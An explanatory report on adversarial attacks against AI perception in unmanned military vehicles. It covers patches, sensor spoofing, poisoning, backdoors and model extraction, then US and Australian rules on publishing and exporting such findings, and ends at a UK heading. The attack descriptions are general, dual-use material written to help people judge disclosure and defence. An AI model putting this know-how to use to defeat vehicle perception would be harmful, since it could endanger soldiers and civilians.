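# Publishing and withholding research on attacks against AI perception in unmanned military vehicles

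## How machine perception in unmanned vehicles is attacked, and what a finding contains

Research on attacks against machine perception looks for ways to make an unmanned vehicle's perception system fail, usually in order to test or improve it. Unmanned vehicles are aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels with no crew aboard, steered by a distant operator, their own software, or both. The perception system consists of the sensors and machine-learning models that turn camera, thermal, radar or laser data into detections and tracks the vehicle acts on. A paper on how to defeat such a system helps engineers repair it, but it may also help an opponent exploit it. Researchers, sponsors and armed forces therefore disagree about how much of this work should be public. Judging their arguments requires knowing what a finding contains, which depends on how the vehicle perceives its surroundings.

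### From camera frame to flight command

A drone following a truck, for example, carries its camera in a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses gyroscope readings to hold the view steady. The software receives each frame as a grid of pixels. A detector, usually a neural network, draws boxes around the objects it recognises and gives each box a category and a confidence score. The detector processes each frame separately, so a second component, the tracker, matches the truck's box in one frame to its box in the next. In some designs, the tracker also proposes the boxes. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes follow-me drones whose tracker stores one picture of the chosen target as a template, proposes several boxes in every later frame, and keeps the box with the highest score.

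The next step, distance control, is crude. An object of real size *s* at distance *d* covers *p = fs/d* pixels, where *f* is the camera's focal length. Most of these drones do not measure *d*. They turn and climb to keep the box in the middle of the picture, and they fly forwards or backwards to keep it at its original size. If the box shrinks to half its width, the software treats the truck as twice as far away and closes the gap. The resulting command goes to the flight controller, which adjusts the motors hundreds of times a second. An error in one frame can affect later frames because the drone's movement changes what the camera sees next.

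Ground robots work in much the same way. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, found that self-driving cars, ground robots and drones share a layout in which perception and localisation feed prediction and planning, which in turn feed control. Drones rely heavily on inertial sensors, which measure rotation and acceleration, because they must constantly stabilise themselves, while cars rely on combining several sensors because they need to know which lane they are in. The survey leaves out newer designs in which a single model turns images into actions, and military vehicles may differ from this layout in ways their owners do not publish.

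### Where an attack enters

An attacker can change the scene without tampering with the vehicle. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this evasion in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The model performs well on its own tests, but the attacker prepares an input that it misclassifies. NIST's physical examples include printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and stickers that mislead a road sign classifier. These are types of adversarial patch, a printed or worn pattern designed to make a vision model misinterpret a scene. On the truck-following drone, a patch makes the detector or tracker produce a false box, which is then passed to distance control. Xie and colleagues exploited this link with a patterned umbrella that drew drones towards the person holding it.

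Attacks on a sensor act one step earlier, before the data reach the model. A laser can add false points to a lidar scan, a radio transmitter can imitate navigation satellites, and sound at the right pitch can make a gyroscope register motion that never happened. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) used sound in this way to disturb a drone's gimbal until the tracker switched to another object. In such attacks, the model may be working correctly on false data.

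In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters some of the training data long before the flight, so that the model learns to make errors. In a backdoor attack, those errors appear only when a chosen pattern is in view, so the attacker has to influence both the training data and, later, the scene. Access to the training data may be easier than it sounds, because developers often start from public data, as Lohn (2020) points out in *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers.

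An attacker can steal a model by recording enough of its inputs and outputs to build a close copy, which NIST calls model extraction, or by breaking into the developer's network and taking the original. Theft does not itself make a vehicle fail, but Lohn worries about it because it makes every other attack easier.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. The attacker can then compute how each pixel affects the output and change the image in the way that most disrupts that output. The altered image *x′* differs from the original *x* by less than some small amount *ε* but receives a different label, often one the attacker has chosen. A patch can change pixels by any amount, but only within its own area. According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is that they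 test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

In a black-box attack, the attacker starts with little or no knowledge of the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST places grey-box attacks between white-box and black-box attacks. In a grey-box attack, the attacker might know the model's architecture but not its trained parameters.

An opponent normally cannot query an army's drone, which leaves an outsider with two main routes. The first is transfer, which means designing the attack on a model the attacker owns and hoping that it works on the drone's model. Lohn explains that a doctored photograph made for one image classifier has a good chance of fooling others, but that it is much harder to make an unknown classifier give one particular wrong answer. The second route is to gain white-box access, which means learning how the target model works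 internally. Xie and colleagues suggest that an attacker could buy the same consumer drone and reverse-engineer it. The military equivalent is to examine a wreck, and Lohn compares white-box access to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against other aircraft of the same type.

### Why a digital attack often fails outdoors

Many attacks begin as edits to image files, where the attacker controls every pixel. Outdoors, the pattern must survive printing, placement and recapture by a camera. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) treats these steps as the obstacle for patches seen from the air. The pattern covers fewer pixels at a distance. A slanted view distorts it, and sun, shade and sensor noise shift its colours. When the vehicle or the target moves, the view changes from frame to frame while the print stays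 the same. Designers try to compensate by optimising the pattern over many simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions at once, but this helps only with the conditions they thought to include.

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), a worn patch worked best when the camera was directly in front and 1 to 1.5 metres away. But Xie and colleagues report that consumer drones typically follow a person from distances of up to about 20 metres. DARPA's *SABER*, a US defence programme that is building a red team for battlefield AI, is based on a related criticism, that researchers test under far more controlled conditions than a battlefield allows.

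Even if a patch fools the detector, other parts of the vehicle's system may stop the attack from working. Trackers tolerate a few missed detections, so an attacker usually has to hide an object in many consecutive frames. A second sensor may also detect what the first one missed. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers had evaluated only four against a system that combines sensors. Small design choices can also limit an attack. Several papers attack a neural predictor that Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, uses only when an object is close and the road lacks clear lane markings.

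Attacks are also harder when a vehicle checks its sensors against each other. In *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, which the US Navy's and Air Force's research offices helped to fund, Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023) simulated a drone with an anomaly detector, which is software that watches for readings that do not fit together. They argue that falsifying only the camera images would probably expose the attack, because the drone's motion soon disagrees with its satellite and inertial data. Their attack falsified the images and the other readings together, so that they stayed consistent with the physics of flight. It also relied on the strong assumption that the attacker already had access to the network carrying the sensor data.

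The processing chain filters out some errors, but this does not make the vehicle safe by default, because the chain can also enlarge others. A tracker that locks onto the wrong object for a few frames may stay with it, and a prediction module will extend a small error in position into the future. A successful attack on a detector therefore does not establish how the vehicle will behave. That has to be measured separately, and many papers do not measure it.

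### A software bug and a learned weakness

Some flaws in a vision system are ordinary programming mistakes. Suciu's *Summoning Demons* lists one in OpenCV, a widely used vision library. The flaw, CVE-2016-1516, is a memory-handling error that could let an attacker run their own code. An engineer can stop the attack by correcting the faulty code and sending out an update.

A learned weakness comes from the values that training gave the model's parameters, which may number in the millions or billions. The code itself runs as intended, so there is no faulty line to correct. Lohn writes that even well-trained models have a "seemingly infinite supply" of such imperfections, and he compares repairing them to fixing hardware rather than patching software. The developer can retrain the model on examples of the attack, which makes the attack harder but doesn't guarantee that it will fail.

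The difference upsets the usual routine for reporting flaws, which is built around a product, a version and a maker. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring and Householder (2021) imagined giving machine-learning flaws the same kind of catalogue numbers as software bugs, and they had to consider learning algorithms and individual trained models separately. Unlike a flaw in one trained model, a flaw in the way nearly everyone trains models has no owner. When CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, issued a notice in March 2020 about neural networks trained by the standard method, it notified no vendor, because the notice described no particular product. CERT/CC also said that it knew of no specific practical solution. The public catalogue of weakness types has an entry for the problem, GCVE's *CWE-1039*, but one of the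 flaws filed under it is a way to bypass the intrusion filter in some Cisco network products, which is very different from making a camera mistake a truck for a tree.

Real vehicles have both kinds of flaw, and a single incident sometimes involves both. Xie and colleagues suspect that two light drones crashed in their tests because the drones lacked a check on the tracker's state that a more advanced drone had. Such a check is ordinary software, and a maker could add it without making the tracker any harder to fool.

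### Five levels of detail

"Publishing the flaw" can mean very different things, and most of the dispute is about how far down the following scale a public text should go. As an example, suppose a university team finds that a certain family of trackers loses a truck when a printed sheet lies on its roof. The case and all its names and numbers are invented.

1. *That a class of weakness exists.* The team writes that trackers which compare a target with a stored picture can lose it when a printed pattern is in view. A buyer learns to ask questions. An attacker learns where to look.
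2. *The general method.* The paper explains which part of the tracker gives way, what quantity the team optimised and how it allowed for changing angles. A specialist could rebuild the attack with some weeks of work.
3. *Working code.* The team posts the program and its data. A student with a graphics card can now produce a sheet in an afternoon, with no need to understand why it works.
4. *A demonstration on a named product.* The team buys a civilian drone, the Plover 2, and reports that it lost the truck on 13 of 20 flights. The attack has left the laboratory, and the maker and its customers know that it concerns them.
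5. *The weakness of one fielded military model.* An army flies a scout drone, the R-7, with a tracker from the same family. One team member, who advises that army, has seen which software version loses the truck and from what height.

The CERT/CC notice describes the weakness in general terms, which puts it at the first level, although it also names public libraries of attack code for image classifiers. From the first level to the third, a reader needs less and less skill. The last two levels add facts about particular machines, and these facts need no method. A soldier who has watched the R-7 lose track of trucks from a certain height has a fifth-level finding that can be stated in one sentence.

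Researchers also publish some levels while withholding others. Li and colleagues released code but, at the manufacturer's request, withheld the names of the commercial models they had tested. Xie and colleagues named three consumer drones. Naming the systems is scientifically useful because commercial systems often behave differently from laboratory prototypes, and readers cannot easily check a result without knowing what the researchers tested. The boundary between the fourth and fifth levels depends on what else is public. If an opponent can read in a sales brochure that the R-7 uses the Plover's tracker, they can learn a good deal about the R-7 from the paper on the Plover, whether or not the researchers considered military use.

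### The choices open to a finder

The team can publish everything it has, including what it has on the R-7. It can publish in part, by releasing the method without the code, the code without the product's name, or the Plover results without mentioning the R-7. It can stay silent. Or it can tell the owner first and publish after an agreed time or a fix, which is called coordinated disclosure. Xie and colleagues informed the manufacturers before any public release.

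The team can combine these choices. It might publish the method at once, give the Plover's maker some months before naming the Plover, and report the R-7 to the army alone. For a learned weakness, though, "the owner" can be hard to identify. The Plover's maker may have licensed the tracker from another company, which trained it on a public dataset, and the army may have no right to alter the model it bought. To reach whoever can repair the flaw, a finder may have to tell all of them, and each extra recipient could leak the finding.

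## United States rules on publishing attack research

No US statute specifically covers attacks on machine perception. What a researcher may publish depends on who paid for the work, what the researcher signed, where the information came from and what kind of vehicle it concerns. One person may be free to publish a result even though another would commit a crime by showing the same result to a student. Several sets of rules can apply to one paper, and permission under one does not count under the others.

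### Classification

*Executive Order 13526* (2009) still governs classified information. Officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage its release could do to national security. The official must have formal authority to classify and be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it, and must fall into one of eight subject categories.

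One category is "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" that relate to national security, and another includes weapons systems. The most specific finding in the earlier example, the software version and height at which the R-7 scout drone loses a truck, fits both. But the ownership condition protects outsiders. A researcher who uses private money to test a shop-bought drone produces nothing for the government, so officials cannot classify the result as Secret, even if an enemy would want it.

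The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide a violation of law, an inefficiency or an administrative error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. An army therefore can't classify the R-7's failures just to avoid embarrassment over buying the aircraft. This protection is weak, since a flaw that embarrasses an army usually endangers its soldiers too, and that danger is a lawful reason to classify. Officials are also supposed to leave information unclassified when they have significant doubt about the need to classify it, but the order gives nobody a right to enforce that in court. Basic scientific research is exempt only if it is "not clearly related to the national security", so the exemption is more likely to cover a paper on how trackers compare pictures than one on hiding vehicles from trackers.

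Most people who handle classified work never make such a decision themselves. They follow a classification guide, which lists which facts about a programme are classified and at what level. A guide for the R-7 might leave the aircraft's name and size unclassified and make its detection range Secret. A contractor can look this up, but an outsider often can't because agencies keep many guides from the public.

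Work based on open sources can still involve classified information. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new that meets the standard for classification. A contractor's report could become Secret if it combined the published paper on the Plover 2, the civilian drone in the example, with scattered details of the R-7's software. A leak does not declassify information, so an employee with a security clearance may not confirm classified details that a newspaper has already printed.

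Contractors and grant holders who think a result should be classified must protect it as if it were classified and promptly send it to the agency responsible for the subject. The agency then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

### Unclassified information that is still restricted

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that the government, or someone acting for it, creates or holds and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy allows or requires an agency to safeguard. The type most relevant to attack research is controlled technical information, which has a military or space application. The Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026), the current version of the department's contract rules on information security, ties this type to the distribution statements on the covers of military technical documents.

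Distribution Statement A allows release to anyone. Statement B limits a document to US government agencies, C to those agencies and their contractors, D to the Pentagon and its contractors, and E to the Pentagon alone. Under Statement F, the office that controls the document decides on any further distribution. A result that would qualify for any statement from B to F is controlled technical information, unless it is already lawfully public. The Pentagon's accepted reasons for restricting a document include vulnerability information, so a report on how to defeat a military tracker is an obvious candidate for restriction.

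A contractor holding such material must keep it on networks that meet a NIST security standard and report any intrusion within 72 hours. In July 2026 the Department of War suspended the next phase, due that November, of its certification scheme for contractors' networks, but contractors still had to meet the standard.

The clause with the most direct effect on authors is *Disclosure of Information* (2016), number 252.204-7000 in the Pentagon's contract rules. Contracting officers, the officials who sign and manage contracts for the government, insert it when a contractor will see or generate unclassified information that may be unsuitable for the public. The contractor may then release nothing about the contract, or about any related programme, to anyone outside its own organisation. There are three exceptions:

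- the contracting officer has approved the release in writing beforehand;
- the information was already in the public domain;
- the project involves no covered defence information, which means controlled technical information and other CUI connected with the contract, and the contracting officer has determined in writing that it is fundamental research.

A request for approval must identify the information, the medium and the purpose, and arrive at least ten business days before the planned release. The clause sets no deadline for the answer, and not receiving one does not count as approval. Subcontractors, which often include universities, send their requests through the main contractor.

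"Anyone outside" includes the manufacturer of a flawed product. If a team working under this clause finds a weakness in the Plover's tracker, it may need the contracting officer's permission before warning the Plover's maker. Coordinated disclosure without that permission can therefore breach the contract, just as a conference talk can.

### The fundamental-research exemption

Universities can accept military money and still publish largely because of NSDD-189, a White House directive titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive followed a 1982 National Academies study of leaks to the Soviet bloc. It defines fundamental research as basic or applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers normally publish and share "broadly within the scientific community". The definition excludes proprietary research,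 as well as industrial development, design and production.

Under the directive, the results of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded research of this kind, the agency is supposed to classify it, and to consider doing so before making the award. It may not impose a milder restriction during the project. However, the directive makes an exception for "applicable U.S. Statutes", which include the export statutes.

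The Pentagon has repeated the policy several times. *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*, from the AAU, an association of research universities, reproduces a Pentagon memorandum that applies the policy to contracts. The Department of Defense (2013) then changed the disclosure clause to address releases from fundamental research. The 2026 contract rules still cite NSDD-189.

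Researchers can lose the fundamental research exemption by agreeing to certain restrictions. According to Ohio University's staff guide, *Exclusions from ITAR and EAR*, the arms export rules stop treating university work as fundamental research if someone restricts its publication, or if the government funds it under specific controls on access and dissemination. SUNY Research Foundation's *Export Control Exclusions and Exceptions* lists award terms that may have this effect, including sponsor approval of publications and approval of foreign staff. The sponsor's identity makes no difference. The University of California warns employees that a restriction in a side agreement, even a spoken one, is enough to lose the exemption.

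Suppose a team studying a military tracker signs an award under which the sponsor must approve each paper. Even if the approval is a formality, the results no longer count as fundamental research, so the details of the tracker may now be export-controlled. If they are, showing the data to a doctoral student from China in the team's own US laboratory is legally an export to China and requires a licence. Showing her the data without one breaks the law, and the sponsor's later approval of the paper does not change that.

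Under the export rules for civilian and dual-use goods in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), research keeps its exemption if a sponsor reviews the manuscript solely to protect patent rights or to check that it does not reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied. A publication restriction suspends the exemption until every restriction has ended. University guidance tends to be stricter, for the good reason that a research office can't supervise every conversation between a professor and a sponsor.

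The exemption also covers only what the research produces. If a manufacturer lends the team controlled design files under a non-disclosure agreement, the files remain controlled. The University of California notes that such an agreement may itself make a licence necessary, even when the project is otherwise fundamental research.

### Export law and the vehicles it covers

The State Department controls exports of defence articles on the US Munitions List under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department controls exports of most other goods, including dual-use items with both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An export can be an email, an upload, a laptop carried abroad or a conversation with a foreign national inside the United States.

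The ITAR apply to research that contains technical data, which is information required to design, make, operate, test, repair or modify a defence article. The term excludes general engineering principles commonly taught at universities and basic descriptions of what a system does. A paper explaining that template-matching trackers can lose a patterned target is close to stating a general principle. The R-7's failure height and software version are much closer to test data on a defence article. The working code falls between the two and is harder to classify, and its status depends partly on the vehicle.

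The July 2026 text of the Munitions List in the Code of Federal Regulations contains these entries, among others:

| Subject | Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | VIII(a)(5) | Unmanned aerial vehicles specially designed to incorporate a defence article |
| Aircraft | VIII(f) | Developmental aircraft with Pentagon funding, unless, for example, the contract identifies both civilian and military uses |
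| Aircraft | VIII(h)(12) | Flight control systems that let drones swarm |
| Ground vehicles | VII(b), (c) | Armed vehicles, and vehicles with listed military sensor, targeting or communication systems |
| Vessels | VI(f)(4) | Control systems for unmanned vessels that perceive, decide and avoid hazards on board |
| Clothing | X(a)(2) | Clothing and face paint specially designed to reduce detection by sensors above 900 nanometres |
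| Camouflage | XIII(g)(2) | Multi-layer systems specially designed to reduce detection in infrared or ultraviolet |
| Software | XIII(i)(1) | Software for measuring or modifying the signatures of defence articles |

The categories for vehicles also cover technical data "directly related" to the listed items. Only the entry for vessels mentions autonomous perception. For ground vehicles, the means of control makes no difference, and the State Department (2025) confirmed that a machine the public would call a robot is subject to the same test. The list changes often enough that relying on an old assessment is risky. A later rule, the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, removed some items, added others and created a licence exemption for certain work on unmanned underwater vehicles.

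An adversarial patch on a shirt or a civilian car mostly falls outside these entries. An ordinary camera records light of roughly 400 to 700 nanometres, while the clothing entry starts at 900 nanometres and the camouflage entry covers infrared and ultraviolet. Clothing specially designed to hide someone from a thermal camera could fall within the list.

A team's code could be controlled, however, if it optimises a pattern for an armoured personnel carrier, which is a defence article. The software entry has no wavelength limit, and other parts of Category XIII cover technical data for altering the visual signatures of military platforms. But "signature" traditionally means what a vehicle reflects or emits. The pattern leaves the carrier in plain view and makes a model mislabel it, and it is unclear whether that reduces the carrier's detectability in the sense of the regulation. Anyone with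 a real case can ask the State Department for a ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination.

Public information is exempt from both sets of rules. Under the ITAR, information is in the public domain if people can generally obtain it through, for example, a library, a published patent or an open conference in the United States. It also qualifies if the responsible government agency has approved it for unlimited release, or if it comes from fundamental research at an accredited American university. It is unclear whether an author without such approval can make technical data exempt by publishing it, or whether publishing it is an illegal export. In 2015 the State Department proposed wording that would have required authorisation before anyone put technical data into the public domain, and presented this as an existing requirement. It left the wording out of the rule it adopted the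 next year. A cautious author assumes that the exemption covers only information that was made public lawfully.

The EAR are less restrictive. They generally do not cover technology that an author makes available to the public without restriction, and they also allow the author to send a manuscript to a journal for that purpose. A separate exemption for vulnerability disclosure lets researchers report a flaw, without a licence, to the people responsible for fixing it. It applies to certain technology for "intrusion software", meaning software that gets past a device's protections to extract data or run outside instructions. The exemption could matter for an ordinary bug in a drone's image library. Researchers normally do not need it to report a learned weakness, because a printed sheet runs no instructions on the drone.

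### The conviction of John Reece Roth

The case of Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, is the standard warning in university export training, and it involved military drones. Between 2004 and 2007, the company Atmospheric Glow Technologies held two contracts with the Air Force Research Laboratory. According to Dedrick, Theodore and Mackie in *Government's Trial Brief*, the contracts were to design plasma actuators, which use ionised gas to influence the airflow over a wing, as flight controls for a small unmanned aircraft. Roth consulted for the company, and part of the work took place in his university laboratory.

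The later phase of the project included plans for drone tests, and its data were under export control. According to Midpage's *United States v. Roth*, a summary of the appeal, Roth proposed dividing the work between an American graduate student and a Chinese one, Xin Dai, who at first would not work with the controlled data. But Dai later gained access to the weekly reports, and both he and an Iranian student could use a test device built for the project. In May 2006 Roth travelled to China with project data and a related proposal. The prosecution's brief described warnings he had received that month.

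A jury convicted Roth on every count, including conspiracy and exporting defence articles without a licence. In 2009, the Department of Justice announced that he had been sentenced to four years in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions in *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011).

Roth had argued that the data were not yet defence articles because nobody had used the technology on a military aircraft, but the appeal court held that the controls apply to every stage of a defence project. He had also argued that a wilful violation required knowledge that the items were on the Munitions List. The court held that it was enough that he knew his conduct was unlawful. A team therefore can't rely on its prototype being at an early stage or on never having read the list.

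The case is less alarming for open research than its reputation suggests. Prosecutors charged Roth over data from a restricted Air Force contract, not for publishing a general result, and he had notice of the restriction. A wilful violation of the arms export law carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. An honest mistake is not wilful, but it can still bring a civil fine, which can exceed $1 million per violation.

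### Patents, promises and access to computers

A secrecy order can restrict a private inventor's own work, which classification normally can't. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency concludes that publishing it would harm national security, even if the government owns no part of it. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. An applicant who discloses the invention anyway may lose the patent and faces up to two years in prison. Information covered by an order also becomes technical data under the ITAR. Secrecy orders don't affect a researcher who never applies for a patent, so a team with a patentable attack or defence has reason to consider whether to file or publish first.

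A non-disclosure agreement binds whoever signs it, whatever the status of the information. Breach usually leads to a lawsuit or dismissal. People with access to classified information sign a government version, which can require them to submit their writing for review before publication for the rest of their lives. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former intelligence officer's book profits because he had skipped this review, even though the government had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information.

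Computer-misuse law concerns how a researcher obtained the finding. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to computers, including those in a drone. Breaking into the maker's server to copy the tracker is unauthorised access, but holding a printed sheet in front of one's own drone is not. Showing the sheet to a stranger's drone is a less clear case, because the Act also covers sending information that intentionally damages a computer, and it is uncertain whether a picture in front of a lens counts. If the drone crashes, prosecutors can bring simpler charges under other laws.

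Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a manufacturer from suing. Copyright law also forbids people to break digital locks on software. The current exemption for good-faith security research runs until October 2027, but it covers only devices that the researcher acquired lawfully or has the owner's permission to test.

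### One finding in four hands

Suppose that four people each discover that a printed sheet on a truck's roof makes a certain family of trackers lose the truck.

An academic tested a shop-bought drone, the Plover 2, with a grant from a civilian science agency that sets no limits on publication. The paper can go to a journal without any government official's approval once the university's research office has checked the award and its export office has confirmed that the drone is a civilian product and that nobody has signed a non-disclosure agreement.

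The academic's easiest mistake would be to agree by email when the Plover's maker asks for 90 days of silence. On a strict reading, the University of California's warning about side agreements covers that promise, and the project could lose its exemption until the 90 days are over. The academic can instead tell the maker when the paper will appear without promising anything, which gives the maker the same time to work on a fix. This mistake would probably lead to a dispute with the university or the maker. Criminal liability would require a wilful export of something that needed a licence, and a consumer drone contains little that needs one for most destinations.

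**A university team with defence funding** has the same drone and the same result, but works as a subcontractor under the Pentagon's disclosure clause. Before the first experiment, the team should have the contracting officer's written determination that the project is fundamental research. If it has this, it can publish much as the academic does, though some programmes, such as DARPA's SABER, add their own terms. If it doesn't, the principal investigator sends the manuscript to the university's research office, which forwards it through the main contractor to the contracting officer. The team then waits for written approval before telling anyone outside, including the Plover's maker.

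A project can easily lose this determination. If the army sends the team a restricted file on the R-7's tracker, the project now involves covered defence information and can't be fundamental research under the clause. A careful team declines the file or sets up a separate project for it, with its own staff and computers. Publishing without approval breaches the contract, which can end the award and put future ones at risk. If the data were also export-controlled, members of the team could be prosecuted under the same law as Roth.

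A contractor's employee who discovers the flaw while testing the R-7 first checks the programme's classification guide. If the finding is classified, she can report it only through secure channels to people with clearance and a need to know, and she cannot publish it until the government declassifies it. If the finding is unclassified, her manager and the company's security and export staff review the text, and the company asks the contracting officer to approve its release. The Pentagon's prepublication office may also review it. The university exemption in the arms rules does not cover her because her employer is not a university.

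If a contractor would rather ignore a flaw that one of its researchers has found, she has one protected way to report it. Federal law shields contractor employees who report a substantial danger to public safety, or gross mismanagement of a contract, to an inspector general, a member of Congress or certain other recipients, which do not include the press. If she publishes a paper without authorisation, she could lose her job and her clearance, and be prosecuted under the arms export law. The Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for wilfully disclosing national defence information.

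An independent researcher finds a crashed R-7 on a hillside, repairs the camera and repeats the experiment in his garage. He has signed nothing, so no contracting officer can forbid him to publish, and his own test results are not government information that an official could ordinarily classify. He is in some ways freer than anyone else in this example, but he also faces the most legal risk. The aircraft still belongs to the government, and knowingly keeping it can be theft of government property, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Because he acquired it unlawfully, he can't count on the copyright exemption if he breaks a lock on its software. His measurements may well be technical data on a listed aircraft, and he belongs to no university whose research exemption could cover them.

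He should first get legal advice and return the drone. Then he can report the flaw to the service that flies it and ask for written approval for public release, or ask the State Department whether his information is controlled. The First Amendment makes it very hard to get a court order blocking publication in advance, but he could still be prosecuted afterwards. If the wreck were a foreign army's drone bought abroad, it would not be American government property, but importing it could require a permit and the Munitions List could still apply.

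### From the award terms to written release

A researcher who wants to publish lawfully can follow these steps. The first two should come before the project starts, when a sponsor can still change the terms.

1. **Read everything that anyone on the project has signed.** This includes the award, subcontracts, employment contracts, non-disclosure agreements and licences for data or software. Look for approval rights over publications, limits on foreign staff, distribution statements and clause 252.204-7000. Ask the sponsor to remove any term the project doesn't need.
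2. **Get the research status in writing.** If the Pentagon's disclosure clause applies and the work is meant to be open, obtain the contracting officer's determination that it is fundamental research. A programme manager's spoken assurance is not a substitute.
3. **Record where each input came from.** Keep anything restricted that the government or a manufacturer supplied apart from the open work.
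4. **Have the export office assess the vehicle, the data and the code separately.** The drone may be civilian while the software for a camouflage pattern is not. If the answer remains doubtful, request a ruling from the State Department.
5. **Limit access until the answer arrives.** Drafts shared with foreign co-authors, cloud folders and laptops taken abroad can all be exports.
6. **Stop if the result may be classified.** Ask the security office how to send it to the responsible agency, and do not describe it in an ordinary email. The agency then has 30 days to decide.
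7. **Settle the patent question.** If the team wants a patent, file in the United States first and wait for permission before filing abroad.
8. **Submit the complete release.** Include the paper, figures, code, data, slides and any notice to the manufacturer. Send them up the chain in order, from the university or company to the main contractor and then to the contracting officer, well before the ten-day minimum.
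9. **Publish the version that the official approved, and keep the written release.** A new experiment added at a referee's request needs a new approval, and so does an answer to a conference question that goes beyond the approved text.

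## Publication and disclosure rules in other countries

Researchers outside the United States may never sign an American contract, but their own countries' laws can restrict what they publish or whom they send it to. Australia and China restrict publication itself in some cases. British and EU export rules mainly control transfer, which means sending or showing information to particular recipients. These rules can still affect publication, because researchers usually have to send a paper to a journal before it can appear.

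### The shared military list

Many countries base their export laws on the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods. The group includes the United States, Britain, Australia and most EU countries, but not China. Its lists have no legal force until a government copies them into national law, often with changes.

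The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022) has an entry that fits attacks on perception better than most of the American ones. It covers countermeasures to military cameras, thermal imagers and image-processing equipment, if the countermeasures are specially designed for military use. A note adds equipment "designed to degrade the operation or effectiveness of military imaging systems", with no limit on wavelength. A printed sheet designed to hide army trucks from a military drone could well qualify, although whether a sheet of paper is "equipment" is debatable. A sheet designed to test the Plover 2, the shop-bought drone in the running example, would not qualify.

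Another entry covers software for military offensive cyber operations, including software that disrupts listed military systems. It exempts vulnerability disclosure only for non-military defence, so a researcher who sends attack code to a foreign army to help it repair its drones can't safely rely on the exemption.

The list also exempts public-domain technology and basic scientific research, which it defines as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Research on making a tracker lose a truck has a practical aim, so only the public-domain exemption could apply, and a new finding doesn't qualify for that until someone has published it.

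### Australia

Under section 14A of Australia's *Defence Trade Controls Act 2012*, anyone who publishes military technology from the country's control list without the defence minister's approval can go to prison for up to ten years. The offence also applies to Australians who publish from abroad, but not to technology already lawfully made public. According to AustLII, an Australian legal information service, a 2015 amendment limited the offence to military technology, so a paper on a civilian drone normally needs no approval.

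The minister can still prohibit a particular person from publishing any listed technology, including dual-use technology, if they reasonably believe that publication would prejudice Australia's security, defence or international relations. Such a ban lasts up to 12 months, and the minister can issue another when it ends. The head of the defence department can impose an interim ban of up to 90 days while the minister decides.

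Australia's regulator, Defence Export Controls, sets out its criteria for approving publication in *Guidance and Examples* (2024). Officials consider, for example, whether publication could weaken Australia's forces or strengthen a potential adversary's. They also consider the harm a refusal would do to Australian research and industry, but only to the extent that this harm would affect security, defence or international relations.

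Amendments that took effect in September 2024 tightened parts of the law but widened its research exemption, which is the change that matters most to authors. The exemption previously covered only basic research. It now also covers applied research, provided that the researchers intend or would ordinarily expect to publish and nobody has restricted disclosure for security or defence reasons. In the examples in Defence Export Controls' *Fundamental Research & Nationality* (2024), a university team that studies general cybersecurity techniques useful to civilian and military systems and publishes openly is exempt, while a researcher on a classified project to develop targeting systems for military drones is not.

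Under the Act's definitions, the exemption covers technology, meaning information, but not software. A team could therefore lawfully publish a paper on deceiving military trackers but commit an offence by posting the accompanying code.

The team can also lose the exemption by agreeing in writing to hold its paper until an army has repaired its drones, because the work then doesn't count as fundamental research until the restriction ends. A spoken agreement does not count in Australia, but it may under the American rules. A delay for the Plover's maker is less of a problem because its purpose is commercial, although the regulator does treat work as disqualified if a defence contractor has the right to approve publications.

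The stricter part of the reform created three offences, with criminal penalties from March 2025. They cover giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside Australia, passing on certain Australian goods or technology abroad, and providing military-related services outside the country. Most transfers to British and American recipients are exempt under AUKUS, the three countries' defence partnership. That exemption applies to supplies and services, and section 14A, which covers publication, has no equivalent exemption. An Australian who is allowed to email a controlled file to a colleague in London without a permit still needs approval to post it on a public website.

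These rules are unlikely to change soon. *The DSGL* (de Ceuninck van Capelle and Khan, 2026) reports that the revisions then under review for the military part of the list concerned sub-orbital craft, blank ammunition and a chemical.

Anyone who comes across a flaw in an Australian military system can report it to the Department of Defence. However, the department's *Defence Vulnerability Disclosure Program* (2025) prohibits physical attacks and attempts to exploit a flaw, and it does not authorise active testing of Defence systems. Holding a patterned sheet in front of an army drone to confirm a suspected flaw would probably break those terms.

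### The United Kingdom

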